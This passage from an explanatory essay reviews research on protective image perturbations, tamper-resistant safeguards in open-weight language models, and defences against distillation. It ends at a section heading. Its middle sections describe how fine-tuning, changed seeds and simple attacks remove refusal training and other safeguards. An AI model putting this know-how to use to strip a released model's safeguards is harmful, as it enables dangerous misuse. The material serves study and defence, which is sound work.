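There are easier ways to opt out. A website's robots.txt file lists which pages automated scrapers, known as crawlers, may visit. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), Liu, Luo and colleagues set up their own websites and found that the training-data crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta obeyed the file, while ByteDance's did not. But many artists can't use it. Of the eight most common hosting services among more than 1,100 artists' websites, only the paid version of Wix let users edit the file directly. Squarespace offered a setting to refuse AI crawlers, which 17% of its artists had turned on. The file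 also covers only one website, whereas a perturbation stays with a picture when someone reposts it.

### Visible damage and better edits

Perturbations have drawbacks even if nobody tries to remove them. Shan and colleagues called Glaze's changes "barely perceptible" in 2023, but the Glaze Project acknowledges that they are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. Mignon Zakuga, who illustrates book covers, runs every picture through Nightshade and then Glaze before posting it. In Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*, she said that a single picture can take hours and that the changes are sometimes noticeable, but that she considers them a "necessary sacrifice".

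A perturbation may even help the adversary. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (Tang, Ayambem and colleagues, 2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to edit protected and unprotected versions of the same pictures. For a photograph of a girl in a pink dress going into a wooden cabin, one prompt described a boy in a blue shirt going into a brick house, and another described two cats on a couch. Two automated scores measured how well each result matched its prompt.

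Edits of photographs protected by PhotoGuard matched the prompt at least as well as edits of the unprotected originals in 54% to 68% of cases, depending on the score and the type of prompt. When the prompt asked for a famous art style instead, the figures were 68% and 78%. For paintings protected with Mist or Glaze, they were between 54% and 57%.

Tang and colleagues explain that the editor tends to replace noisy areas with new content. A perturbation adds to the noise, so the editor replaces more of the picture with whatever the prompt describes.

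The results for Mist and Glaze are close to half, so they are weak evidence that the adversary benefits at all. The experiment also didn't involve fine-tuning, which Glaze is mainly meant to disrupt. The evidence is stronger for PhotoGuard, but the adversary doesn't always want a close match to the prompt.

*PREEMPT* (2026) measured semantic similarity instead, on a scale where an unedited, unprotected picture scores 1. After editing, unprotected pictures averaged 0.73, compared with 0.47 for Mist, 0.45 for PhotoGuard and 0.27 for AdvDM. The two studies are compatible if a perturbation makes the editor follow the prompt more closely and keep less of the original. That would frustrate someone who wanted to put two particular men at a wedding, because the men have to stay recognisable, but not someone who wanted any picture of a wedding.

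*PREEMPT* also found that the ordinary processing of pictures when people share them generally did not defeat the protections. A perturbation can therefore still hinder a casual user who makes no effort to remove it, which is part of the developers' case for imperfect tools.

### What artists and scrapers do

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists about AI. 83% had done something to protect themselves, and 71% of that group used Glaze. Other common measures were posting less work, posting it at lower resolution, and moving to websites with better protection against crawlers. The researchers recruited artists through professional networks and social circles, and Shan and Zhao co-wrote the study, so artists in general probably use Glaze less.

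The survey gives some support to the claim that artists knowingly use imperfect tools. Among artists who had not heard of robots.txt before, 77% doubted that AI companies would obey it, yet 47% of all the artists surveyed had adopted it or were interested in doing so. However, distrust of AI companies doesn't show that artists understand the limits of Glaze, and the survey did not measure whether Glaze users published pictures they would otherwise have withheld.

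Some artists probably do keep posting their work online because of these tools. Zheng told UChicago News that the tools give artists hope and allow them to continue posting. This is what the tools are for, but if the protection fails, it is the harm that Hönig and colleagues describe.

Artists may also struggle to judge how well they are protected. In an online discussion called *How "protected" are we?*, one artist gave a chatbot a picture protected with Nightshade. The chatbot described it accurately except for the signature, and the artist wondered whether a higher setting would work better. But Nightshade is designed to spoil models that train on a picture, so a finished model's description reveals little about whether the protection works. The Glaze Project adds to the difficulty by telling artists that adding noise, resizing and compression don't break Glaze, and explaining only further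 down the same page that adding noise and then upscaling had significant results against version 1.1.

False confidence in Glaze harms some artists more than others. An illustrator who lives on commissions has to post samples anyway. If she already has 200 unprotected pictures online, an imitator has more than enough to copy her style. Posting more because she trusts Glaze hardly increases her risk, though Glaze can't do much to reduce it either. An artist who would otherwise have published almost nothing, or who is about to show a new style, risks much more by trusting Glaze.

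There is very little public evidence on whether scrapers remove protections in practice. According to *New data poisoning tool lets artists fight back*, MIT Technology Review asked Meta, Google, Stability AI and OpenAI how they might respond to Nightshade and got no answer. Zhao told UChicago News that some people at AI companies were unhappy about the tools and that many others supported them, but he didn't mention any countermeasures. Hönig and colleagues point out that forgers could have been removing the protections from the start, but report no cases of it. A company that cleans or discards protected pictures has little reason to announce it, and an artist whom no one has imitated can't tell whether Glaze deterred a forger or nobody tried.

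## Safeguards built into model weights that are then released

The developer of an open-weight model is in a position much like that of an artist who posts a protected picture. The developer can build safeguards into the weights before release, but an adversary who downloads the model controls every later change to his copy, and the developer cannot update it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

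A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and replies with separate filters. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without those filters, so the developer has to rely on safeguards inside the model. The usual safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A few steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment to the parameters, can undo it. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards.

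Unlike the artist, the developer knows exactly which model the adversary will start from, so her protection doesn't have to transfer to an unknown one. But her safeguard consists of weights that the adversary can change.

### Training against simulated attacks

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The threat model for their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), limits the adversary's computing power to, for example, 500 steps of fine-tuning. They reason that someone with enough computing power for a large share of the model's original training could train a model without safeguards instead.

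TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this safeguard scrambles the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, when it processes text on the subject. The software then simulates an adversary who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, measures how unsafe the result is, and adjusts the original parameters so that the next simulated attack achieves less. It does this 750 times. With $\theta$ for the parameters and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the parameters after a simulated attack, the objective is

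$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term averages over different simulated attacks and is low when the attacked model is still safe. The second is low when the released model keeps its ordinary abilities. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between these terms. Tracing exactly how each parameter affects the outcome of 64 steps may not be feasible, so the software treats the change made by the attack as a fixed amount added to $\theta$.

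The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. An earlier method tried to make the adversary's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the loss very high for the first few steps of an attack, but it then fell again. For dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the attacked model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over the words that might come next. Eventually, the predictions stayed spread out throughout the simulated attack.

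They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called WMDP. These questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons without being dangerous themselves, and guessing gets 25% of them right. The table gives the model's accuracy, averaged over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks where it says "after attacks":

| Subject | No safeguard | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | Best other method, after attacks |
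|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

The protection lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, 64% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 73% for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning that were not included in its training.

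### Changing the seed and training for longer

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, under the developers' own threat models. RepNoise pushes the model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples.

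The original RepNoise test used the training examples in the same order every time, so it always produced the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the shuffling. They found that trying different seeds could be enough to make both defences fail. An adversary can repeat an attack and keep the most harmful model, so an average over seeds would still understate the risk.

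Other small changes, including different training software and slightly different training settings, also had large effects. Sometimes changing the format of the test questions was enough. That is hard to explain if the model has lost the knowledge, and Qi and colleagues found that methods meant to remove information often leave it in a form that is easy to recover.

They recommend that developers make narrower claims, as manufacturers of safes do. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a burglar has to worry about guards and police, while nobody interrupts an adversary working on his own copy of a model.

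Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, asked what happens if the adversary just keeps training. They first sorted 15 defences by how their developers had represented the future adversary in the training objective, and found four templates:

| What the defence tries to ensure | Defences |
|---|---|
| The model stays safe after any small change to its parameters or activations | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
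| Its activations on harmful text contain nothing useful | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| A short simulated attack leaves it safe, or else useless | TAR, MLAC, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
| Getting better at harmful tasks makes it worse at ordinary ones | SEAM, SDD |

KT-IPA combines two templates. Most of the defences are designed to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, but CTRAP, SEAM and SDD are mainly designed to make the model useless if it does learn it, which would also frustrate an adversary who wants a capable assistant.

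All four templates assume a limited adversary. In the first, for example, the developer minimises the worst loss over a set $\Delta$ of allowed changes,

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta + \delta)$$

much as adversarial training does for pictures. But a perturbation on a published picture never grows, while an adversary who continues to fine-tune can move the parameters well outside $\Delta$. Simulated attacks have a similar limit, because the developer has to stop simulating at some point.

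Zloczower and colleagues then tested six of the defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used three learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment, for a total of 72 runs. In each run they fine-tuned the defended model on harmful examples three times over and measured it at 21 points. They did the same to undefended copies. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, scored replies from 0 to 1 for how useful they would be to someone making a harmful request.

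In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The smallest rise was only 0.022, but the mean was 0.372 and the largest was 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference.

The clearest exception was VAA on Zephyr, whose harmfulness score never rose above 0.069. But this model was already less capable at release, scoring 0.425 on tests of general ability, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. Some other runs ended with a model that was more harmful but also less capable. VAA on Qwen3 finished at 0.241 for harmfulness, but its general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, about what guessing would give, so an adversary gains little from a model like that. But with CTRAP on Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while ability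 fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, even though CTRAP is supposed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model.

Each run used a single seed, and the researchers built the defended models themselves, so the defences' own developers might have got better results. The six defences tested did not include TAR or RepNoise. However, the attack was very simple. It used one public dataset and did not try to exploit weaknesses in any particular defence. A real adversary could also make more than three passes through the data, so even VAA's success on Zephyr might not last.

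*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that models protected by TAR or SEAM can be attacked without fine-tuning. Before these simpler attacks, the success rate of harmful requests was below 10% in most tests. The attacks raised it to between 16% and 96%.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. For each model and each of nine kinds of tampering, software searched for the settings that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. Every model reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The version of TAR released by its developers lowered the highest StrongREJECT score by 0.12, but it scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test before any attack, compared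 with 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none of the defences resisted all the attacks while leaving the model useful.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and mostly harmless data. After tuning, Booster lowered the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Such a defence may still be worth having, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards, and many users who fine-tune a model don't intend to make it dangerous. Against deliberate attacks by independent testers, the best defences withstand several hundred steps of fine-tuning, according to the review by Casper and colleagues. Developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples.

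### Leaving the knowledge out

These safeguards are all added to a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed text related to biological weapons from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

Their filter first looks for terms from a list drawn up by a language model. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data. A small classifier can then check the remaining documents and keep the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded all of these documents, which must have included a lot of ordinary biology. They still found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

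O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the missing subjects. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence about whether each model contained the knowledge. They fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons. A model protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on dangerous text, soon recovered its ability to answer the biothreat questions, while the filtered models did not improve. The articles could hardly have supplied the answers, so the circuit-broken model must already have contained them.

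Filtering a model's training data doesn't stop the model from using the same information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstract, but no combination of defences held when the adversary both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an adversary who already has the right paper may not need much help from the model. A more capable model might still help an adversary find the paper, understand it, or combine it with others, but a test with the answer in the prompt doesn't measure this.

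Filtering also seems to work only for certain kinds of harm. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models did not reliably resist attacks. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because being rude, or willing to help with a crime, doesn't depend on precise facts found in a few documents. Results vary even for filtering out knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite an ineffective attempt on gpt-oss, and they consider it an open question whether filtering can separate closely related skills, such as attacking and defending computer networks.

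Resisting 10,000 steps may not be enough. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took about 17 hours on two professional graphics cards, which comes to about $100 at an assumed $3 per card per hour. They admit anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, and suggest the real obstacle is finding good training text. In their tests, the adversary had a ready-made collection of 24,453 papers. Producing the WMDP datasets and questions had cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. But nobody has established how much of it an adversary would need.

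### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

Purification works because a perturbed picture still contains everything the artist painted. Filtering training data is more like keeping the picture offline. By this comparison, filtering ought to be a different kind of safeguard from the others, because an adversary cannot recover from the weights what was never in them.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, show that this doesn't settle how quickly a model can learn the missing material. Consider a toy model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which receives a number $x$ that is either 1 or −1. Its output is $abx$, and the right answer is $x$. If the developer releases it with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the output is always zero and reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is

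$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(abx - x)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$$

At the released values, raising $a$ lowers the loss at a rate of 1, so a single gradient step of size 1 sets $a$ to 1 and makes every answer correct. If the developer instead releases the model with both parameters at zero, the output is also always zero, but changing either parameter alone has no effect on the loss, so gradient descent never changes them. This second model is still no safer against someone who can edit $b$ by hand.

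Rosati and colleagues then tested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They made the filtered model learn faster by rewriting its parameters in a way that took little effort and left all its answers unchanged. After 293 training steps, the rewritten model correctly answered 69.3% of the questions it had trained on, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the original filtered model. They also used this method to make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the original filtered one. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance.

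That is a serious challenge to filtering, but their own figures are slightly more favorable to it. On questions not used in the fine-tuning, which better test recovered knowledge, the rewritten filtered model reached 54%, compared with 45% for the original filtered model and 60% for the unfiltered model. The remaining six-point gap is small for an average of three runs. The experiment was also far shorter than the 10,000-step attacks, so it doesn't show how the rewritten model would compare after that many steps. Rosati and colleagues say that filtering can be useful, and that their proofs only rule out treating the absence of information as a guarantee.

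Filtering may also work better in combination with other measures during the original training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that deliberately made the model worse at medicine, the unwanted subject. To match an unfiltered model's ability to predict medical text, an adversary fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. This is a large improvement, but it is measured in fine-tuning tokens, and the results from Rosati and colleagues show that such measurements can depend heavily on how the adversary trains.

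Removing knowledge therefore differs in kind from hiding it only in that the adversary has to obtain the material from somewhere else, so filtering is most valuable for knowledge that is rare and hard to find. The difference in how long it takes to teach the model this material is one of degree, because everything else the model has learned, including ordinary biology and chemistry, makes the missing part easier to pick up.

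### What developers report

Casper and colleagues reviewed what developers had published about ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety, in anything from a sentence to a full section, though some of these passages were about later stages of training. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Only OpenAI reported testing what an adversary could do by fine-tuning its model, gpt-oss. It published these tests in a separate paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The review also covered image and video models commonly used to make deepfakes. The documentation for FLUX and Wan2.x included a few sentences on selecting data for safety, and the documentation for the others covered none of these measures.

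The review's list of models dates from October 2025, so it may miss later improvements. Developers may also do more than they publish. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) had reached a similar conclusion from public documents, that leading developers did not appear to test thoroughly what their models could do with the safeguards removed.

Casper and colleagues offer three possible explanations: developers don't use these measures, they use them without saying so, or the measures aren't good enough yet. The *TamperBench* results make the third quite plausible for tamper-resistant training. Developers have little reason to use a defence that they expect to fail and to make the model worse at other tasks.

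A developer doesn't need a working defence to fine-tune her own model and see how dangerous it becomes, so the lack of one doesn't explain the lack of tampering tests. If she expects the safeguards to fail, the fine-tuned model is a better guide to the risks of release than the model with its safeguards intact. She has to run the test before release, while she can still keep the weights private.

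## Altering a model's outputs to stop others from copying it

Others can copy much of what makes a model valuable even if its developer keeps the weights private, because the model's outputs are good training data for other models. In distillation, someone asks a capable model, the teacher, many questions and trains another model, the student, on the answers. The most useful answers include a reasoning trace, the model's written working, because the student can then learn how to solve a problem as well as the solution. Researchers have tried to alter these outputs so that customers can still use them but students learn little from them.

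Distillation costs far less than developing the original model, so competitors can use it to catch up. Students also often fail to inherit the teacher's safe behaviour, such as its resistance to jailbreaks, according to *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025). *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) recounts that American developers accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling their models in 2025 and again in 2026, and that DeepSeek's researchers denied the 2025 accusation. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in July 2026, and US security agencies accused several Chinese companies of it in September, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

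### Antidistillation sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Savani and colleagues introduced antidistillation sampling, which changes the probabilities before the pick to favour tokens that would make a student model worse if it trained on them.

The provider doesn't know which student the adversary will train, so it uses a small stand-in model, just as Glaze uses a surrogate. Write $\theta_P$ for the stand-in's parameters and $\ell$ for its error on a set of test questions. The provider could train the stand-in for one step on each possible token and see whether $\ell$ rises, but that would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. A small training step on token $v$ changes the error in proportion to

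$$\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\ \nabla \log p(v;\theta_P) \rangle$$

The same number also measures how fast the token's log-probability rises when the stand-in's parameters move in the direction that increases its error. The provider therefore makes a second copy of the stand-in, moved a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in that direction, and compares the two copies' predictions:

$$\hat\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p(v;\ \theta_P + \epsilon \nabla \ell(\theta_P)) - \log p(v;\ \theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

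If the slightly worse copy finds a token more likely, training on that token would tend to make a student worse. Running each copy once gives the scores for all possible tokens. With $p_T$ for the teacher's own probabilities, the software then picks the next token from

$$p_{\text{new}}(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(v)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(v)\right)$$

Here $\tau$ controls how random the output is, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

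Suppose the teacher is halfway through a word problem and only three tokens are possible. With $\tau = 1$, the formula multiplies each probability by $e^{\lambda\hat\Delta}$ and rescales the results. The numbers here are invented, with $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Score $\hat\Delta$ | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Divide" | 70% | −1 | 0.61 | 44% |
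| "Now" | 25% | +1 | 1.65 | 42% |
| "purple" | 5% | +2 | 2.72 | 14% |

The most helpful token becomes less likely and a harmless filler word becomes more likely, but the chance of nonsense also nearly triples. The strength $\lambda$ acts like the perturbation budget, except that it doesn't cap how much any one token's probability can change.

Savani and colleagues used a teacher with seven billion parameters, a stand-in with three billion, and a student of similar size to the stand-in but from a different model family. The defence transferred to this student. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it could push the student's accuracy below its level before distillation while the teacher still answered 70% of the questions correctly. Simply making the teacher's outputs more random did this only once the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%. However, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues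 (2026) measured the same teacher's normal accuracy at about 87% in *The Distillation Game*, so at 70% customers would get wrong answers more than twice as often.

The altered text can also be visibly damaged. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) shows a trace containing the words "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber" and reports that about 59% of the average trace had no meaningful content.

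### Adversaries who clean, repeat or select

Savani and colleagues' simulated adversary asked each question once and trained on whatever came back. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with an adversary who made a little more effort. When the adversary removed obvious defects from the collected text, the student became more accurate than it was before distillation at every setting that kept the teacher's accuracy at 70% or higher. When the adversary could also make twice as many queries as there were questions, then at the three mildest of the five settings the student did almost as well as one trained on unaltered outputs.

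A provider can't easily block the extra queries. Honest customers who get a wrong answer will ask again, so the provider has to allow more queries when a defence causes more wrong answers. Libon and colleagues estimated how many queries an honest customer would need and gave the adversary the same number. At the stronger settings, this let the adversary recover nearly all of the student's lost accuracy.

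They conclude that a claim about such a defence means little unless it specifies how many queries the adversary can make, how many different questions he has, and which features of the provider's service he can use. Changing one optional feature, which some providers offer and others have removed, raised the student's accuracy by about five more percentage points.

Allouah and colleagues tested an adversary who made no extra queries and only gave more weight in training to the outputs that seemed most useful. On GSM8K, this raised the student's accuracy from 34% to 52%, compared with 57% for a student of the undefended teacher. Against this adversary, the defence therefore lowered the student's accuracy by about five points, about as much as it lowered the teacher's.

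### Reinforcement learning after distillation

These tests all measured the student immediately after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a capable adversary would then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training makes its successful attempts more likely. In one comparison, a three-billion-parameter model averaged 20% on three sets of maths problems after distillation alone, 24% after reinforcement learning alone and 31% after both.

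They then tested antidistillation sampling with a much smaller student, which had half a billion parameters, and a teacher with 1.5 billion. The table gives the student's average accuracy on the same three sets:

| What the student was distilled on | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.3% | 40.3% |
| Unaltered outputs | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| Outputs altered enough to cut the teacher's performance by 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% |
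| Outputs altered enough to cut it by 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| Outputs altered enough to cut it by 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% |

The two milder settings lowered the student's performance at first, but reinforcement learning closed the gap. The damage lasted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher was also nearly useless to customers.

This is weaker evidence against the defence than it looks. Reinforcement learning alone reached 40.3%, so distillation had added almost nothing on average for the defence to remove. Minerva Math, one of the harder sets, is more informative. The student reached 36.9% there without distillation, 39.4% with unaltered outputs, and 39.2% to 39.3% with the two milder alterations. The altered outputs were therefore about as useful as the originals, though even the originals added only 2.5 points.

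A second experiment, with a three-billion-parameter student from the Llama family, had the opposite result. After reinforcement learning, the student averaged 27.9% if it had trained on unaltered outputs, 22.3% or 21.4% with the two milder alterations, and 24.3% with no distillation. Training on the altered outputs was worse than not distilling at all. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the student may have done worse simply because its teacher was worse, and doubt that any provider would accept a 10% loss of performance. The explanation matters little to a provider who only wants the copy to be bad, but the performance loss is a strong objection to using the defence. Together, the two experiments show that a test before reinforcement learning can be badly misleading, but not that reinforcement learning always undoes the damage.

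Javaheri and colleagues also explain why it might. They found that distillation lets a student solve a wider range of problems at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes those occasional successes reliable. An alteration that only makes the student less reliable would still leave many occasional successes for reinforcement learning to build on. They tested this only on mathematics and on students of up to three billion parameters, far smaller than the models a rival company would train.

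They found a similar weakness in the defence that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already use, which is to show customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace. After reinforcement learning, the summaries were about as useful to an adversary as full traces.

### Rewriting, deleting and built-in defences

Several newer designs try to avoid the damaged text or the extra computation of antidistillation sampling. Their developers tested some against adaptive adversaries, but none of the main experiments followed distillation with reinforcement learning.

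Allouah and colleagues' own defence, Product-of-Experts, blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a stand-in student:

$$p_{\text{new}}(v) \propto p_T(v)^{1-\gamma}\, p_P(v)^{\gamma}$$

A larger $\gamma$ makes the output more like what the student could have generated itself, so the student learns less from it. On GSM8K, this method took 1.6 times the normal generation time, compared with 2.9 times for antidistillation sampling, and the traces stayed more readable. When the adversary gave more weight to useful outputs, the student reached 49%, about the same as with the older method.

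In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) instead reword the finished trace. They remove asides such as "Hmm" and "Wait", which carry little information for people but have a large effect on training, and put each conclusion before the steps that lead to it. People can follow an argument in that order, but a model that has to state the conclusion first can't use the steps to work it out. Most participants in a small survey found the reworded traces about as informative as the originals. The effect on student models was modest. One with 32 billion parameters scored 46.9% on a mathematics competition instead of 54.2%.

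*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more aggressive form of rewriting. A second language model rewrites each trace, following instructions that the researchers optimised to harm stand-in students. Student accuracy fell by as much as 61%, while the teacher's accuracy rose. Ma and colleagues tested the method against an adversary who paraphrased the traces and another who gave more weight to the informative steps, and both ended up with even worse students.

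The teacher improved because the rewriting model corrected its mistakes. But that model, gpt-oss-120b, is many times larger than the seven-billion-parameter teacher. A company protecting its best model has no better one to do the rewriting, so it shouldn't expect the same gain. Allouah and colleagues also found that this kind of rewriting can considerably reduce the quality of the reasoning.

Hartman and colleagues want a defence that is hard to notice, because an adversary can discard or replace any output that looks altered. Their method, TARS, finds the sentences that most influence the rest of a reasoning trace and deletes some of them, starting with those that contain doubt, planning or self-checking. They report that asking each question several times and keeping the longest answer did not help an adversary in their tests.

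TARS never changes the final answer, so the teacher's measured accuracy stays the same no matter how much of the explanation it removes. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the harm to a customer who wants to follow the reasoning. When TARS deleted up to 15 sentences from GSM8K traces, an automated judge's score for coherence, fluency and completeness fell from 4.9 to 1.7. On harder problems with longer traces, deleting up to five sentences lowered the score only from 4.6 to 4.3.

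Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, train the defence into a small add-on to the teacher, called CALA, so the provider doesn't need to run a stand-in for every token. Compared with no defence, generation took 22% longer with CALA and about three and a half times as long with antidistillation sampling. They tested CALA against an adversary who discarded the fifth of the traces that his own model scored as most unusual. At CALA's strongest setting, this filtering raised the student's accuracy from 34.2% to 44.6%, above the 41.3% it reached against antidistillation sampling. At the mildest setting, filtering raised accuracy by less than one point, but CALA also gave much less protection there. They did not test paraphrasing.

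### Looking at many queries together

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any defence applied to one response at a time can work for general use. A mathematician who wants a proof and an adversary who wants training data may ask the same question, and leaving steps out of the answer harms both. They make an exception for narrow subjects where the provider is willing to refuse to answer. They cite Anthropic's report that its restrictions on cybersecurity questions stopped a rival from distilling Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity skills.

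The provider has options that an artist lacks, because the adversary has to keep requesting new responses. The provider can change its method before the next response, limit each account's queries, close accounts and watch for bulk collection. It can also withdraw features that make copying easier. For instance, many providers used to return token probabilities but have since restricted them.

None of this affects outputs that the adversary has already collected. He can keep them and train on them again when better methods appear, as a company can with old photographs. The outputs probably lose value faster than photographs of a face, though, because newer models soon give better answers.

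Javaheri and colleagues recommend more work on batch-level defences, which judge a set of related queries together. Thousands of varied proof requests in a short time might reveal distillation, even though a single request would not. These defences could also catch other misuse that takes many queries, such as using a company's model to grade a rival model's answers during training, or searching automatically for jailbreaks. They infer from the available reports that providers currently detect distillation only after it has happened. Detecting it in time to stop it is hard because adversaries reportedly spread their queries over many accounts in different places.

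*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a way to make extra accounts less useful without detecting them. Normally, two accounts that ask the same question get two independently chosen answers, and the adversary learns something from each. The method links the random choices across accounts, so the second answer adds less. Each customer still gets outputs with exactly the usual probabilities. The method weakened distillation in experiments with images and text, but the paper leaves more advanced adversaries to future work. The method would presumably hinder an adversary much less if its accounts all asked very different questions.

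A provider can also try to prove copying afterwards. Ma and colleagues hid an association in 10% of the teacher's traces and then checked whether students had learned it. For a student with eight billion parameters, five test questions detected the association in all 100 trials, with no false alarms for a model that had not trained on the marked traces. The association survived filtering and paraphrasing, but they did not test it against reinforcement learning.

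## When a defender who moves first can still hold

A defender who moves first doesn't always lose. For example, someone who sends an encrypted message can't change it afterwards. An adversary may copy it, keep it for decades and know exactly how the encryption method works, yet the message usually stays secret.

Five conditions explain most of the difference between encryption and a tool like Fawkes: whether the defender can change the protection later, whether it removes information or only hides it, whether it relies on a secret or a proof, how many tries and how much feedback the adversary gets, and whether the adversary needs to succeed only once.

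### A secret key and a hard problem

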